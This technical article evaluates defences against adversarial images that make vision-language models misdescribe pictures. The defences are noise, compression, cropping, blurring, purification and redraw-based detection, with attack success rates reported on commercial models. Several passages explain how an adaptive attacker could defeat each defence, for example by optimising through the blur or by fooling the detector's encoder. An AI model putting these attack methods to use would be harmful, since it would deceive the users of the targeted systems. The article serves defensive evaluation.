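Adding random noise to the image is a defence that requires no training. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a photograph of sunflowers has been altered so that the victim model describes a bird on a branch. With some added noise, the model describes a bird on a sunflower, and with more noise, it describes sunflowers again.

Random noise undoes the attack, which the simplified linear model of small pixel changes cannot explain, because in that model noise has so little effect that it would barely weaken the attack. This suggests that the altered image sits in a small region where the encoder's output is unstable, and that a modest change in almost any direction moves the image out of it.

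Measurements by Malik and colleagues fit this account. They compared the visual features that LLaVA's language model receives for clean and adversarial images. Adding noise to the adversarial image raised the average cosine similarity between the two from 0.53 to 0.71, closing 38% of the gap to a perfect match. Noise changed the features of clean images much less. In their most robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, and adding noise hardly changed it.

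Noise raised ordinary LLaVA's scores under attack from almost zero to levels comparable with those of the robust models, and left its clean scores largely intact. Malik and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the noise. This attacker averaged the loss over several noisy copies at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{n}\big[L(x+\delta+n)\big]$$

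Here n is a random noise pattern drawn from a range that includes the defender's, and L is the loss the attacker wants to raise. The defence still helped substantially, but the paper reports that the gains do not extend to an attacker who has full access and adapts completely to the defence. It therefore recommends noise only as a practical measure against attackers with less knowledge.

Their tests attacked the complete LLaVA model, and newer transfer attacks may tolerate noise better. M-Attack already averages over random crops, and an attacker could easily add noise to the same loop. An image optimised to work under many random changes is less likely to depend on one fragile arrangement of pixels.

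Malik and colleagues also tried warning the model in the prompt that the image might have been altered. Against the strong attack, this barely helped a model that used ordinary CLIP. The warning doesn't give the language model any better information about what the image shows.

### Compression, cropping and blurring

Yuan and colleagues tested three simple treatments against FRA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on commercial models. They applied each treatment to the finished adversarial image, then asked the model to describe the result. The first was JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75. The second cropped the image to its central 90% and enlarged it again. The third was Gaussian smoothing, a slight blur that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours.

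The table gives success rates for 100 image pairs at a budget of 16 and a pass mark of 0.5. The first row comes from a separate test of FRA-Attack on 100 pairs, probably the same ones.

| Attack and treatment | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRA-Attack, untreated | 82% | 43% | 55% |
| FRA-Attack, JPEG | 80% | 48% | 55% |
| FRA-Attack, crop | 83% | 59% | 63% |
| FRA-Attack, blur | 29% | 3% | 22% |
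| M-Attack-V2, JPEG | 71% | 35% | 45% |
| M-Attack-V2, crop | 67% | 47% | 51% |
| M-Attack-V2, blur | 21% | 5% | 13% |

JPEG compression at this setting is close to useless against FRA-Attack. Cropping may even help the attacker, as it raises FRA-Attack's success on GPT-5.4 from 43% to 59%. With 100 pairs, some of that rise could be chance, but a plausible reason is that both attacks use random crops while building the image, which makes it more likely to work after being cropped and enlarged.

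Blurring is the only one of the three that works, and it works surprisingly well for such a light filter. With the published settings, the centre pixel keeps a weight of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+2e^{-2}+2e^{-8}}\right)^2\approx0.62$$

and its neighbours contribute the other 38%. Independent random noise would keep about 64% of its strength, equivalent to reducing a budget of 16 to about 10. Yet FRA-Attack's average success rate falls to 18%, below the 28% it reached without any defence at a budget of 8. The attack evidently depends on fine patterns more than a count of pixel values would suggest.

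Yuan and colleagues designed FRA-Attack to favour coarser patterns, and they present these results as evidence that it survives such treatments better than M-Attack-V2. It does in eight of the nine combinations of treatment and model. The exception is GPT-5.4 with blurring, where both attacks have almost no effect.

The test leaves out the attacker who knows about the blur. A blur is only a weighted average, so gradients pass through it without difficulty. Write B for the blur, f for the surrogate and x_tar for the target picture. The attacker could then maximise

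$$\cos\big(f(B(x+\delta)),\,f(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

with the same loop as before. The gradient would favour patterns that survive the filter, and the attack would probably recover some of its success. It might not recover all of it, because ruling out the finest patterns gives the attacker fewer useful changes within the same budget.

Results for ordinary images are also missing. A slight blur should barely affect the description of a dog on a beach, but it could make small print harder to read. JPEG compression and cropping would also do some harm, and they would protect less than blurring. A crop, for example, can remove a sign at the edge of the picture.

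### Redrawing the picture

Purification goes further than blurring by rebuilding the image with a generative model, often a diffusion model. The model adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step, producing a picture that resembles its training images. This is meant to remove the engineered pattern while keeping the scene. Malik and colleagues mention earlier work that purified images designed to make vision-language models produce harmful text, which is a different attack. Yuan and colleagues leave learned defences to future work, so their blurring results don't show how FRA-Attack would fare against purification.

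The main setting is how much noise to add. Too little leaves part of the perturbation in place, while too much destroys detail that the generator then has to fill in, so it may change the number on a door or turn small print into nonsense. A fair test would therefore measure accuracy on text and fine detail as well as captions. It would also let the attacker optimise through the purifier, or at least through a similar public one.

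Another approach keeps the image and checks the answer. The victim describes the image, a text-to-image model draws that description, and a detector compares the drawing with the original. With p(x) for the victim's description, h for the text-to-image model and e for the detector's image encoder, the score is

$$s(x)=\cos\big(e(x),\,e(h(p(x)))\big)$$

If the photograph shows a street and the victim describes an otter, the drawing will show an otter, so the score should be low. The detector flags any image whose score is below a threshold.

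The choice of e is critical because AttackVLM optimises almost exactly this score. Its image-image objective moves the altered photograph's embedding close to that of an image generated from the target sentence. If the attack succeeds, the victim model outputs something like that sentence, and the detector generates a similar image from it. If e were the attacker's surrogate, the detector would then find a very close match and pass the altered photograph, perhaps with a higher score than many unaltered photographs get.

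The detector therefore needs an encoder to which the attack doesn't transfer. A robust encoder is a natural candidate, since images built with ordinary CLIP hardly affected the captions of models that used one. Those transfer tests only suggest that it would work in a detector. An attacker who knew about the defence could also add the robust encoder to the ensemble. The attack would then have to fool the victim and the detector with the same small perturbation, which is harder than fooling either alone.

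Redrawing also requires generating a picture for every image, and an accurate but brief description can produce a drawing that looks quite different from the photograph. A strict threshold would therefore flag many ordinary images. Loosening it would let through small deceptions, such as a wrong number of people, because both pictures would still show much the same scene.

### What the tests say about commercial models

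Yuan and colleagues test each treatment on top of whatever the provider already does to an image, so their untreated results already include the effect of any compression or resizing by the provider. Outsiders can't tell from the success rates which of these steps a provider uses. They also can't check directly for a robust encoder because, as Yuan and colleagues note, the models' visual architectures are not public.

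FRA-Attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on about four images in five, despite any defences active during the tests. Blurring the images slightly beforehand reduced that to fewer than one in three. A provider could repeat the comparison internally with an attacker who knows about the blur, and also measure how much worse the model does on its users' ordinary images when they are blurred.
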